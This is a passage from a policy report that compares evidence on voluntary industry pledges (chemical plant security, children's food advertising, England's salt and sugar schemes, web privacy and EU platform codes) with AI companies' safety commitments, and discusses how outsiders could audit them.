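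Federal officials praised this work but found it inadequate. In October 2002 the heads of homeland security and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both said that voluntary efforts alone were not enough, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. The main problem was coverage. About 15,000 American facilities held large amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, and many of them were waterworks, fertiliser suppliers, food warehouses and paper mills rather than chemical companies. Stephenson (2005), in *Homeland Security*, testified for the GAO that only about 1,100 of the facilities, or 7%, came under Responsible Care's security rules, and nobody knew what most of the others were doing about security.

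The size of that gap depended on what officials counted. Stephan (2005), of the Department of Homeland Security, told senators that council members had 80% to 90% of American chemical production capacity. He also said that about 20% of high-risk sites took part in no measurable voluntary programme, according to FMLink's *Homeland Security secretary calls for regulations in chemical security* (2005). The industry could therefore call its code nearly universal while the GAO called it marginal, and both had figures to support their description. The figure for high-risk sites is the closest measure of the danger, because a terrorist needs only one badly guarded plant.

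Officials also disagreed about what compliance proved. Stephenson said the third parties did not have to verify whether a plant had assessed its weak points properly or whether its new measures were adequate. Stephan said their check covered "competent completion" of the assessment.

Stephan concluded that "entirely voluntary efforts" would "not sufficiently address security for the entire sector", though he acknowledged that his department had no specific, credible information about an immediate threat to the industry. The case for legislation rested on known gaps and a lack of information about plants outside the code, rather than on an attack. Much of the industry agreed. EHS Today's *At Senate Hearing Chemical Industry Supports Security Rules* reports that refiners and makers of speciality chemicals asked Congress for federal standards with enforcement powers, though they also wanted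 credit for what companies had already done. Companies that have paid for security have reason to want a law that makes their competitors do the same.

Congress then gave the department authority to write rules, and the department published the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) on 9 April 2007, according to CISA's *CFATS Rulemaking*. This was four and a half years after the first official statement that voluntary action was not enough.

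Under CFATS, any facility with more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to tell the department. Officials could then require a security assessment, sort facilities into four tiers of risk and demand a security plan from those at high risk. Each plan had to meet 18 performance standards on matters such as fencing, staff vetting and incident response, but the facility chose how. In July 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 facilities, according to the American Coatings Association's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Update*. That was about a fifth of the number that had worried officials in 2005, because the rules focused on the most dangerous sites.

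Congress had given the programme an expiry date and kept extending it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years, but opponents in the Senate blocked a motion to take up the bill, and the programme lapsed on 28 July. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reports Senator Rand Paul's objections that the rules burdened business, kept new companies out and duplicated other federal programmes. A 2021 GAO review had found some overlap with six other programmes, but also gaps between them.

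Facilities are again responsible for their own security. They can keep their fences and guards, but they cannot replace the programme's checks of employees against the terrorist watchlist, which only the government can do. The GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) calls this a gap that poses substantial risks. It also reports that federal chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. Binding rules can disappear, as voluntary promises can, and in this case the government also lost much of its expertise.

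### What nuclear power had that chemicals lacked

Defenders of self-regulation often point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Its inspectors visit plants and assess how well they are run. The scholar Joseph Rees credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees's work, identify three things INPO had that Responsible Care lacked.

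The institute had few members, so a careless one could not easily go unnoticed. Government regulation limited competition between power companies, so an operator that spent heavily on safety had less reason to fear losing business. The institute also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, a federal agency that could close a plant. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, the institute had twice given its own assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

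A company that ignored Responsible Care's pollution code faced no comparable threat, because many of the emissions in question were legal. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders" who can investigate a company and have no stake in protecting it.

However, the nuclear industry's success is harder to demonstrate than the chemical industry's mixed record. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost all companies tend to adopt a code at the same time, which leaves no non-members to compare with members. Federal regulators also tightened their own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is unclear how much credit the institute deserves.

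*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) treats nuclear power and aviation as models for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies. But AI developers compete hard, and no American agency can shut down a model the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor. The European Commission has a more similar power, since it can restrict a model's sale.

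### How much of this works for AI

These statistical methods would work poorly for AI, first because there are too few companies. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had almost 24,000 plant-years of data, and their result was still only marginally significant. Ten AI developers observed for ten years would provide 100 company-years. At the chemical plants' accident rate, that would mean about one serious accident, too few to show whether a commitment had halved the risk. Counting each model separately would add less evidence than it seems to, because models from the same company share staff, methods and management.

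AI commitments also lack a good comparison group, because most leading American developers signed the Seoul commitments and a company that declines one pledge has often signed another. Dirtier chemical companies joined their industry's code, which could make it look worse than it was, but AI commitments could look better than they are if the more careful developers sign first.

Mandatory reporting on AI also started too late to show how companies behaved before they made voluntary commitments. The Toxics Release Inventory began two years before Responsible Care, so researchers could see how members behaved before they joined. AI companies made their first collective promises about two years before the EU or California required them to report serious incidents. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries, and theirs depended on a law that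 forced both members and non-members to disclose their emissions. A voluntary code that lets companies choose what to report will seldom produce the evidence needed to judge it.

Narrower comparisons are still possible because companies published their safety frameworks at different times between 2023 and 2025. A researcher could check whether each company tested its models for longer, or held more of them back, after publishing its framework. The results would be suggestive at best, since models were becoming more capable and competition was growing over the same period.

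The reasoning federal officials applied to plant security does not require a comparison group. They asked how many dangerous sites there were, how many were outside the code, and what anyone knew about the rest. The same count is feasible for AI even with a handful of developers, provided it covers every company with a sufficiently dangerous model, including companies in other countries and those that release their models' weights.

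## What happened when food and advertising pledges were measured?

Food advertisements are public, so outsiders can check pledges about them far more easily than pledges about safety inside a chemical plant or an AI company. Researchers who watched children's television in the United States found that companies kept every promise, but the mix of foods they advertised barely changed. In England, researchers read companies' plans and found that the companies had probably already begun much of what they pledged. But England had also run a voluntary salt programme, under closer government supervision, that did lower salt consumption.

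### American companies kept every pledge

In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that food marketing was putting children's health at risk. It urged companies to advertise healthful foods instead, and Congress to legislate if they did not. The same year, food companies and the Council of Better Business Bureaus set up the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative. Each member, including Coca-Cola, Kellogg, Kraft and McDonald's, wrote its own pledge about advertising to children under 12. By early 2009 there were 15 members. Four had promised not to advertise to young children at all, and ten of the rest had promised to advertise only products they themselves defined as "better for you".

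Kunkel, McKinley and Wright (2009), in *The Impact of Industry Self-Regulation on the Nutritional Quality of Foods Advertised*, tested these pledges for the advocacy group Children Now. They recorded 139 children's programmes on seven networks and classified all 534 food advertisements, as Kunkel's team had done in 2005 and 2007. They checked whether each product advertised by a member company met that company's own standard, and graded every product on a government scale for parents. "Go" foods, such as vegetables, are good at almost any time, "Slow" foods are for a few times a week, and "Whoa" foods, such as sweets and chips, are for special occasions.

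All 381 advertisements from member companies complied with the pledges, yet 68.5% of them were for Whoa foods and only 0.5% were for Go foods. Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer (2015), in *Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, repeated the study with advertisements from 2013. All 247 advertisements from members again complied, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Most Foods and Beverages Advertised to Children Fall Short of Federal Standards* (2015). The table gives the share of food advertisements that promoted Whoa products in each year.

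| Year | All companies | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 84.0% | 78.7% | 98.7% |
| 2007 | 79.4% | 76.4% | – |
| 2009 | 72.5% | 68.5% | 82.9% |
| 2013 | 80.5% | 75.3% | 92.5% |

A comparison of 2009 with 2005 would have shown a modest improvement, but most of it had disappeared by 2013. Non-members had also improved more than members by 2009, as in the chemical industry. However, a single restaurant chain, Chuck E. Cheese's, placed 43% of non-members' advertisements that year, so a change of plan at one or two companies could have moved the non-members' figure.

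Companies could keep every pledge without changing much because they had written the definitions. General Mills allowed a cereal up to 12 grams of added sugar per serving, so it could advertise Cocoa Puffs. Kraft allowed no more than 25% of a cereal's calories to come from added sugar, a limit Cocoa Puffs would have exceeded. ConAgra capped children's meals at 500 calories, Burger King at 560 and McDonald's at 600.

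Kunkel and colleagues also combined the companies' own rules into a common standard, using the strictest limit any member had set for calories, fat, saturated fat, added sugar and sodium. Only 12% of the meals and 8% of the cereals in members' advertisements met it. The industry had little basis for objecting that outsiders had invented these limits, though no company had promised to meet all of them.

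Members also kept their promise to use popular cartoon characters only for products that met their standards. Yet the share of their advertisements with such characters rose from 8.8% in 2005 to 15.2% in 2009. About half of the advertisements with these characters in 2009 promoted Whoa foods, down from 88% in 2005.

Another weakness was that the pledges did not cover companies that had not joined. These companies placed 29% of the food advertisements in 2009 and 30% in 2013. Hershey and Cadbury had given up advertising sweets to children, but Topps, a non-member that made Ring Pops, placed about 5% of food advertisements.

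Children's television did carry fewer food advertisements per hour, an improvement the percentages don't show. The number fell from 10.9 in 2005, about nine of them for Whoa foods, to 7.6 in 2009, of which 5.5 were for Whoa foods. The sweet makers' withdrawal may have contributed. Kunkel and colleagues thought the fall was consistent with a general shift of marketing money to the internet, which their study did not cover.

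### The industry's reply

Elaine Kolish, who directed the initiative, accepted that companies had complied but rejected the verdict on nutrition. In *Prepared Remarks of Elaine D. Kolish* (2009), she called the government's scale a "woefully inadequate" test of self-regulation because it did not capture improvements within a category. Companies had changed the recipes of dozens of products. Some cereals advertised to children had once contained 16 grams of sugar a serving, but by then none had more than 12. She also argued that nobody could have expected packaged-food makers to switch to selling fruit and vegetables within two years.

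Kolish was right that the scale is crude. It put waffles in the Slow category and sweetened cereals in Whoa, however little sugar they contained. Cheerios, with one gram of sugar, counted as a sweetened cereal because sugar was the third ingredient on the label. Even so, 92% of the cereals in members' advertisements failed the test built from the companies' own limits, a test that Cheerios passed.

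The argument was the same six years later. Kolish told KCUR's *Promises, Promises* (2015) that the sugar limit for cereals had come down to 10 grams, while Kunkel complained that companies had "very self-interested definitions of what constitutes a healthy food". They were judging the pledges against different aims. Kolish wanted companies to improve the products they already sold, and a cereal with a third less sugar met that aim. The Institute of Medicine had asked companies to advertise different foods, and by that standard they had made little progress.

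### What changed when the definitions changed

At the end of 2013 the initiative replaced the companies' separate definitions with common limits for each type of food. *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* (Powell, Leider and colleagues, 2024) assessed advertising in 2013 and 2022 against limits on fat, sugar and sodium that four federal agencies had proposed. On children's programmes, the share of members' food and drink advertisements that exceeded at least one limit fell from more than 90% to about 51%. Non-members' share fell by only 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the age of the children watching.

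This is better evidence of an effect than anything from the initiative's first six years, because members improved much faster than other companies. It does not isolate the common limits as the cause, since the initiative tightened them again in 2020. It also excludes restaurants. An industry programme still set the limits, but individual companies could no longer set their own to suit their products.

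By then the definition of children's programming mattered more. The pledges apply only to programmes with a large share of children in the audience, recently set at 30%. In 2022 more than 90% of the food advertisements that children saw appeared during other programmes, such as family programmes. Across all television, about 69% of members' food and drink advertisements seen by children still exceeded a limit. Children were seeing far fewer food advertisements than in 2013, but Powell and colleagues note that earlier evaluations attributed such declines largely to children watching less television.

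Companies also tended to promote the less nutritious of their approved products. Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris (2023), in *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*, scored the approved foods from 0 to 100 for nutrition. The typical food advertised on children's channels scored 47, and the typical unadvertised one scored 72. Britain bars advertisements to children for foods that score 62 or less.

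### England's Responsibility Deal

In March 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies and other organisations in England made pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. According to *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*, the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, said such partnerships would secure "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". The deal had 781 signatories by April 2015, but signing up is weak evidence that any of them changed what they did.

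Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England*, tried to find out. Their evaluation, which the Department of Health funded, covered six food pledges on subjects such as salt, calories and saturated fat. Companies had no counterparts outside the scheme with whom the researchers could easily compare them, so Knai and colleagues estimated additionality from the plans that signatories submitted:

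1. Two researchers read each plan separately and judged whether the Deal could have brought about the actions in it. A third helped to settle disagreements.
2. They counted an action as new if the company promised something specific that it had not yet begun, such as adding 10% more vegetables to its dishes by a set date.
3. They counted it as possibly new if the company was extending earlier work. A company that had already cut saturated fat in most of its products might promise to do the rest.
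4. They counted it as not new if the company had already finished, or had been doing the same thing for years.

The researchers judged that 37% of the actions were clearly under way regardless of the Deal and another 37% possibly so. At most about a quarter looked new. The method was generous to the companies because it took their accounts at face value, and a company has an incentive to present old work as a response to the government's request. A promise to continue existing work can still have some value if the company would otherwise have stopped, but the researchers could not tell that from a written plan.

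Some of the new actions were also unlikely to achieve much. About half of the signatories to the calorie-labelling pledge for restaurants and takeaways planned to show calories where customers choose their food, but several reviews found that such labels did not appear to reduce the calories people ordered. None of the pledges covered changing prices, restricting marketing or cutting sugar, the measures that Knai and colleagues considered most effective. A company could therefore take new action and fully keep its pledge while changing people's diets very little.

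### Salt: a voluntary programme that worked, then slowed

Salt reduction began before the Deal. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency, a government body, aimed to cut average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010. It consulted the industry and in 2006 published voluntary targets for 85 types of food. Average intake fell by 16%, according to a study that Knai and colleagues cite. That is about 1.5 grams, less than half the cut the agency wanted. Judged only against its target, the programme failed, although few voluntary schemes have a better record of changing what people eat.

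The law did not require companies to meet these targets, but the agency pressured them in other ways. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* describes how the agency tracked the salt in individual products through a database and measured the salt in people's urine through national surveys. It also devised front-of-pack "traffic light" labels that showed shoppers which products were salty, and ran a public campaign to make them care about salt. Companies could not choose easier targets for themselves, and the agency could find out whether they had fallen behind without relying on their word.

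Product data show that companies cut the salt in breakfast cereals by 57% and in sweet biscuits by 25% between 2004 and 2011. Consumers also contributed, since the share of adults who said they were trying to eat less salt rose from 34% to 43% after the campaign. Nobody can say exactly how much of the fall in salt intake came from each.

The Responsibility Deal gave companies more freedom to set and monitor their own salt targets. Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, estimated the effect with an interrupted time series, a method that compares a trend before and after a policy changes. In its simplest form the model is:

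salt intake = a + b × year + c × years since 2011 + error

Here a is the starting level, b is the yearly change before the Deal, and c is how much the yearly change shifted afterwards. Between 2003 and 2010, men's salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a day each year and women's by 0.12. After 2011 the yearly falls shrank to 0.11 and 0.07 grams, so c is positive for both. Assuming the earlier trend would otherwise have continued, men were eating about 0.6 grams a day more after seven years than they would have been.

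Laverty and colleagues then used a computer simulation of the English population to estimate how the difference would affect health. They projected about 26,000 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 3,800 of stomach cancer if the slower trend lasted from 2019 to 2025. The middle half of the simulated results for cardiovascular disease ranged from 20,000 to 31,000 extra cases.

The study's conclusion depends on what would have happened to salt intake without the Deal. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, Alun Hughes of University College London said the assumption that intake would have kept falling at the old rate was plausible but "impossible to verify". He also noted that the samples were small and that each survey tested different people. Tom Sanders of King's College London, the most sceptical of the experts, thought the projected illness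 was extraordinarily high for such a modest change in salt. He suggested that progress had stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food. Companies may well have made the easiest cuts first, in which case the decline would have slowed under any policy.

The measurements are uncertain too. A later modelling study, *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets*, cites a fall in salt intake of 1.0 gram a day between 2000 and 2018, roughly what Laverty's trend implies for 2003 to 2010 alone. The time series is therefore decent evidence that the Deal did not bring the faster progress Lansley had promised, but much weaker evidence that it caused any particular number of illnesses.

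### Sugar: a voluntary target beside a tax

Britain next tried a voluntary target and a tax side by side. In 2016 the government asked the food industry to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the foods that contributed most to children's intake, such as biscuits, cereals and chocolate. Most soft drinks were covered by the Soft Drinks Industry Levy, which took effect in April 2018 and rises with a drink's sugar content. The government exempted milk drinks and unsweetened juices from the levy and set voluntary targets for them. The UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022) reports the results.

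| Products | Policy | Change in average sugar content |
|---|---|---|
| Foods bought in shops | Voluntary target of 20% | Down 3.5%, 2015–2020 |
| Foods bought in cafés, restaurants and takeaways | Voluntary target of 20% | Down 0.2%, 2017–2020 |
| Soft drinks under the levy | Tax | Down 46%, 2015–2020 |
| Packaged milk drinks | Voluntary target of 20% | Down 29.7%, 2017–2020 |
| Packaged yogurt drinks | Voluntary target of 20% | Down 7.1%, 2017–2020 |
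| Packaged blended juices | Voluntary target of 5% | Down 2.8%, 2017–2020 |

The gap between 46% and 3.5% partly reflects differences between the products. Sugar is easier to replace in drinks, where companies can use sweetener and water, than in biscuits or chocolate bars, where it also provides bulk and texture. Milk drinks support this explanation, because their makers beat a voluntary target while exempt from the levy. But they may also have feared that the government would extend the levy to them if they missed the target.

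The figures have other weaknesses. The drinks figure starts in 2015, almost three years before companies had to pay the levy, so it includes cuts they made in anticipation of the levy and any they would have made without it. The averages depend on what people buy as well as on recipes. Sugar in sweet spreads fell by 10%, largely because shoppers bought more peanut butter. The final year included the first six months of the Covid pandemic. Officials could not test whether the smaller changes were due to chance. They also reused the previous year's nutrition data for 426 products, which may have hidden some late improvements.

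These problems make it hard to say how much better the tax worked, but the food industry still missed the voluntary target. The largest cut in any food category was only 15%, in breakfast cereals. The total weight of sugar sold in the targeted foods rose by 7.1% because people bought more of them, partly during the pandemic. Sales of taxed drinks also rose, by 21%, yet households in every social group bought at least 28% less sugar in them.

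### Measures that exposed the weak pledges

The Responsibility Deal reported hundreds of signatories, and the American initiative reported perfect compliance. Researchers found the weaknesses when they measured outcomes, such as which foods were advertised, how much salt was in people's urine and how much sugar people bought. Most AI promises are still about activities, such as hiring an auditor. Catastrophes are too rare to use as a measure, but an evaluator could track how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards, or how long a company takes to fix a dangerous fault after learning of it.

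The results depended just as much on who wrote the definitions. An audit that holds an AI company to its own risk thresholds could find full compliance, as happened with General Mills under its own sugar limit. A test modeled on Kunkel's composite standard would need no new law. An evaluator could collect the strictest threshold and safeguards that any developer has published for each kind of risk, and check which companies' models would meet them all. This would be harder than comparing calories, because developers mostly describe their thresholds in words, but it would show whether one company was releasing models that a competitor's rules would have stopped.

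Evaluators need a baseline from before a pledge takes effect. Kunkel had recordings from 2005 and 2007, and the salt researchers had urine samples from before 2011. Knai and colleagues had no comparable record of what each company was doing before it signed, so they had to infer it from the wording of plans. They also could not track progress properly, because companies' reports for 2014 had overwritten those for 2013 on the government's website. Unless somebody kept a dated record of AI companies' controls from before the Joint Commitment, a future evaluator will have the same difficulty telling what the commitment changed.

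## How did regulators judge the promises of online companies?

Outsiders can only partly check whether online companies keep their promises. Anyone can read a website's privacy policy, but only the company knows what it does with its visitors' data. American and European regulators judged promises about privacy, hate speech and disinformation, and each verdict depended on how much the regulators could check without the companies' help.

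### Privacy notices on American websites

In the late 1990s American law said little about what most websites could do with personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wanted the industry to regulate itself, and judged it by four "fair information practices" that governments had developed since 1973:

- notice, which means telling people what information a site collects and how it uses it;
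- choice, which lets them refuse further uses such as marketing;
- access, which lets them see and correct their data;
- security, which protects the data from misuse.

In March 1998, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff surveyed more than 1,400 websites. The FTC reported that in a sample of 674 that represented American commercial sites in general, only 14% gave any notice of how they handled personal information, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. Of 212 children's sites, 89% collected personal information from children and 1% first obtained a parent's permission. The FTC asked Congress for a law to protect children, and Congress passed one four months later, according to the FTC's 1999 account.

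On adults' privacy, the FTC gave the industry more time. In July 1998, the FTC's chairman told Congress that government would need more power unless companies showed "broad-based and effective" self-regulation by the end of the year (Pitofsky, *Consumer Privacy on the World Wide Web*, 1998). He set no numerical threshold, so nobody could tell at the deadline whether the industry had met that standard. The next year, a survey by Mary Culnan of Georgetown University found that privacy notices had become more common but contained little, and a majority of the commissioners voted to wait again.

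The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) repeated its own survey in early 2000. It examined a random sample of 335 sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month, along with 91 of the 100 busiest sites. Some staff searched each site and printed every statement about privacy, and others scored the statements against the four practices. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) gives the results, and the table compares them with those of earlier years.

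| Share of sites | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample: any privacy statement | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Random sample: all four practices | – | 10% | 20% |
| Busiest sites: any privacy statement | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Busiest sites: all four practices | – | 22% | 42% |

The jump from 14% to 66% probably exaggerates the improvement, because the 1998 sample covered commercial sites of all sizes and the later samples covered only busy ones. The scoring was also generous. A site that wrote "This is a secure order form" counted as having made a privacy statement, and one that let users update an email address could get credit for access. Even so, only a fifth of the sites that collected personal information covered all four practices. Only 8% of the random sample displayed a seal from one of the private programmes that monitored compliance.

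However, the survey recorded only what sites said. It did not show whether a site that promised all four practices followed any of them, or whether a site that never mentioned data protection still guarded its data carefully.

In May 2000 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to issue a report asking Congress to make the four practices compulsory for consumer websites.

### The dissenters and the change of course

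Orson Swindle, one of the two commissioners who voted no, called the report "embarrassingly flawed". The majority had argued that self-regulation could not ensure that the whole market would follow the best companies. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, he replied that no voluntary programme had ever done that, so "no numbers can ever be high enough". His objection had merit because the FTC had never said what share of sites would be enough.

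Swindle also showed how much the result depended on the scoring. Each practice, taken alone, appeared on between 43% and 55% of the randomly chosen sites. The survey gave credit for choice only if a site let visitors refuse both marketing and the sharing of their data. If it had accepted either one, the share of the busiest sites credited with all four practices would have risen from 42% to 63%. He complained that the 1999 survey had used easier criteria, which made progress since then look slower than it was. His most serious objection was that the majority had not weighed the costs of a law against its benefits.

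The basic finding still held, because even on the scoring most favourable to the industry, only 27% of sites in the random sample covered all four practices. Swindle argued more persuasively that a site might not need all four to treat its visitors fairly.

Thomas Leary, who dissented in part, objected that the survey measured "inputs", the policies that companies posted, rather than "outputs", their effect on consumers. *Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary* points out that the FTC's own website gave only notice. But Leary wanted a law requiring clear privacy notices from shops as well as websites, since people cannot retrieve personal information once it has spread. Four of the five commissioners therefore favoured some kind of law, and the vote was close because they disagreed about the remedy as much as about the evidence.

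CBS News reported at the time that it was unclear whether Congress was serious about passing internet rules. Then a new president appointed a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, who dropped the request. "At this time, we need more law enforcement, not more laws," he said in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* (Muris, 2001). He thought it was too soon to know whether anyone could write a workable law and pointed to a recent one that made banks send customers "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". He also saw no reason to regulate websites differently from other businesses and wanted better data on costs.

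Muris cited the 1998 and 2000 surveys as evidence of success, because nearly all of the most popular sites now had privacy notices. The majority in 2000 had taken the same surveys as evidence of failure, because few notices covered all four practices. They disagreed about what the industry had to achieve, which no further survey could have settled.

Muris did propose a better way to check whether companies kept their promises. FTC staff would plant names in companies' customer lists and see whether other firms obtained them, which would test conduct without relying on the company's account of it. He also planned to spend 50% more on privacy. A site that promised nothing had little to fear from the enforcement of existing promises. Critics objected that this approach would penalise the companies that had made good promises, according to Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda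 Attacked*.

The finding that most sites lacked basic protections was sound, but Congress never passed the law that the FTC had requested because the commissioners disagreed about the remedy and a new chairman could reverse the recommendation. More than two decades later, the United States still had no general privacy law, although California and several other states had written their own. Congress had passed the children's law quickly in 1998, but that law required much less, and hardly anyone could defend collecting a child's details without asking a parent.

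A count of published AI safety frameworks has the same weakness as the count of privacy notices.

### Testing how platforms handled hate speech

In Europe, outsiders tested what companies did. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed on a code on illegal hate speech with the European Commission, the EU's executive body, in May 2016. Instagram, TikTok and others joined later, according to the Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*. The companies promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove posts that broke the law.

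The monitoring worked like mystery shopping. Anti-racism groups and other organisations looked for posts they considered illegal under national law, reported them to the platform, and recorded how fast it responded and whether it removed the post, so they needed no data from the companies. In the seventh round, in spring 2022, 36 organisations from 21 countries sent 3,634 reports over about six weeks, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022).

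| Monitoring round | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

An evaluation that stopped in 2020 would have reported a clear success. The later decline was visible because the organisations kept using the same method. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021) shows that the decline was not uniform, since Instagram and Twitter removed more in 2021 than in 2020. In 2022 only YouTube improved, to 90.4%, while Twitter removed 45.4%.

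Despite the decline, every company still met the promise on speed, because they had promised only to review the majority of reports within a day. A company could fall from 90% to 51% and still comply. The European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) described the results as a slowdown in progress. This was possible only because the monitors had recorded the actual rates, not just whether each company passed.

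Removal rates are harder to interpret than response times. A company that deleted every reported post would score 100% but would also remove much lawful speech. In 2022, Facebook disagreed with the reporting organisations on 15.5% of the posts they reported, and YouTube on 3%. If the organisations had picked more borderline posts that year, the removal rate would have fallen even if the companies had not lowered their standards. The sample was also not designed to measure how much hate speech the platforms contained.

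It is hard to say how much of the rise up to 2020 the code caused, because a German law may have caused some of it. Since January 2018, that law had required large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. Platforms that hired moderators to comply could use the same systems in other countries.

The organisations sent 2,765 of their reports in 2022 as ordinary users and 869 through channels reserved for "trusted flaggers", whom the platforms recognise as experts. Removal rates for the two routes differed by 25.4 percentage points, compared with 13.5 a year earlier. A test that used only the special channel would have misrepresented how platforms treated the public. Evaluators of AI models could make the same comparison by sending identical dangerous requests from an ordinary account and from one the developer knows is a tester's.

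### Disinformation and the data that platforms kept

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation began in October 2018 with Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising bodies. Microsoft and TikTok joined later. A group of platforms and advertising associations drafted the code's 15 commitments, which included closing fake accounts, labelling political advertisements and helping researchers. Each signatory chose which commitments to accept, and Twitter declined two.

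The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) examined the code's first year. It drew on the companies' own reports, checks by national broadcasting regulators, a consultancy's study and a review of the 2019 European elections. It credited the code with getting the main platforms to label political advertisements and put them in searchable public libraries for the first time in the EU.

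The companies also reported large totals, such as the 2.19 billion fake accounts that Facebook disabled in the first three months of 2019. But nobody outside Facebook could tell how many fake accounts remained, or whether a higher total meant better policing or more fakes. The companies' reports lacked the information the European Commission needed on the most important points.

| What the European Commission wanted to know | What the platforms supplied |
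|---|---|
| How much manipulation targeted each EU country | Worldwide or EU-wide totals |
| Whether warnings and fact-checks changed what people read | Descriptions of the tools, with no data on their effects |
| Whether disinformation sites lost advertising income | Counts of action against many kinds of misleading advertising |
| Whether the libraries held every political advertisement | Libraries with limited search tools, which platforms could alter or restrict |

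Researchers could not fill the gaps because platforms' data sharing with them was "episodic and arbitrary", according to the assessment. The European Commission admitted that public authorities still depended heavily on what the platforms chose to give them. The Commission could not tell whether the code had reduced disinformation, and it treated this as a fundamental shortcoming of the code.

Outsiders could establish one breach without inside data. The signatories had promised to choose an independent organisation to review their annual reports, but they never managed to hire one. The code's only penalty was expulsion, which the other signatories had to be willing to impose. The six companies in September's Joint Commitment have made a similar promise to hire outside auditors, and it will be just as easy to see whether they keep it.

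The consultancy, Valdani, Vicari and Associates, proposed two sets of measures. Each platform would report the first set, which included how much advertising money went to the 100 most prominent disinformation sites. For the second, a representative group of volunteers in each country would let researchers monitor which news sources they visited. Evaluators could then estimate, without the platforms' data, how much disinformation reached people, though they would still need that data to find out why.

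### From a voluntary code to a legal right to data

When the assessment appeared, European Commission vice-president Vera Jourova said "the time has come to go beyond self-regulatory measures", EUbusiness reported. The Commission was already preparing the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, so the assessment supported an existing plan. The Commission can propose EU legislation itself, whereas the FTC in 2000 could only recommend that Congress pass a law.

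A stronger disinformation code came first, in June 2022, with 34 signatories and 44 commitments. It required large platforms to report figures for each EU country in a common format. Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the previous October, left the code in May 2023. Nobody could make it stay, but the Digital Services Act still applied to it. Under the act, the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, pay for a yearly independent audit, and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

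The European Commission brought both codes under that law in 2025, starting with a revised hate speech code in January and followed by the disinformation code on 1 July. Signing is still voluntary, and keeping the commitments helps a large platform show that it complies with the act. But its yearly audits must cover the commitments it has accepted, which gives companies a reason to accept fewer. In January 2025 Google said it would drop the disinformation code's commitments on fact-checking before that code came under the act.

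Access to data has changed more than the promises have. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to ask the largest platforms for internal data to study these risks. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data and running an inadequate advertising library. Five years earlier, the Commission could do little more than complain about similar gaps.

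Outsiders can test a released AI model much as the anti-racism groups tested platforms, by sending it requests and recording what it does. They cannot do this with a model that a company is still training or uses only internally. The evidence about such a model is in test results, logs and incident reports that the company holds, and an auditor hired by the company sees them on terms it has agreed to. An evaluator with a legal right to those records could find a breach that the company would rather not report.

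## Does the public record show that AI companies kept their promises?

The public record only partly shows that AI companies kept their promises. Companies have published a good deal about what their models can do and how they test them, but little about how they guard model weights or what would make them hold a model back. Outsiders have established few clear breaches, but this offers limited reassurance because much of the commitments' wording is too loose for anyone to prove a breach, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

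### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House promises. They worked in three steps:

1. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. The promise to guard model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can reach the weights.
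2. They searched what each company had published about itself up to 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.
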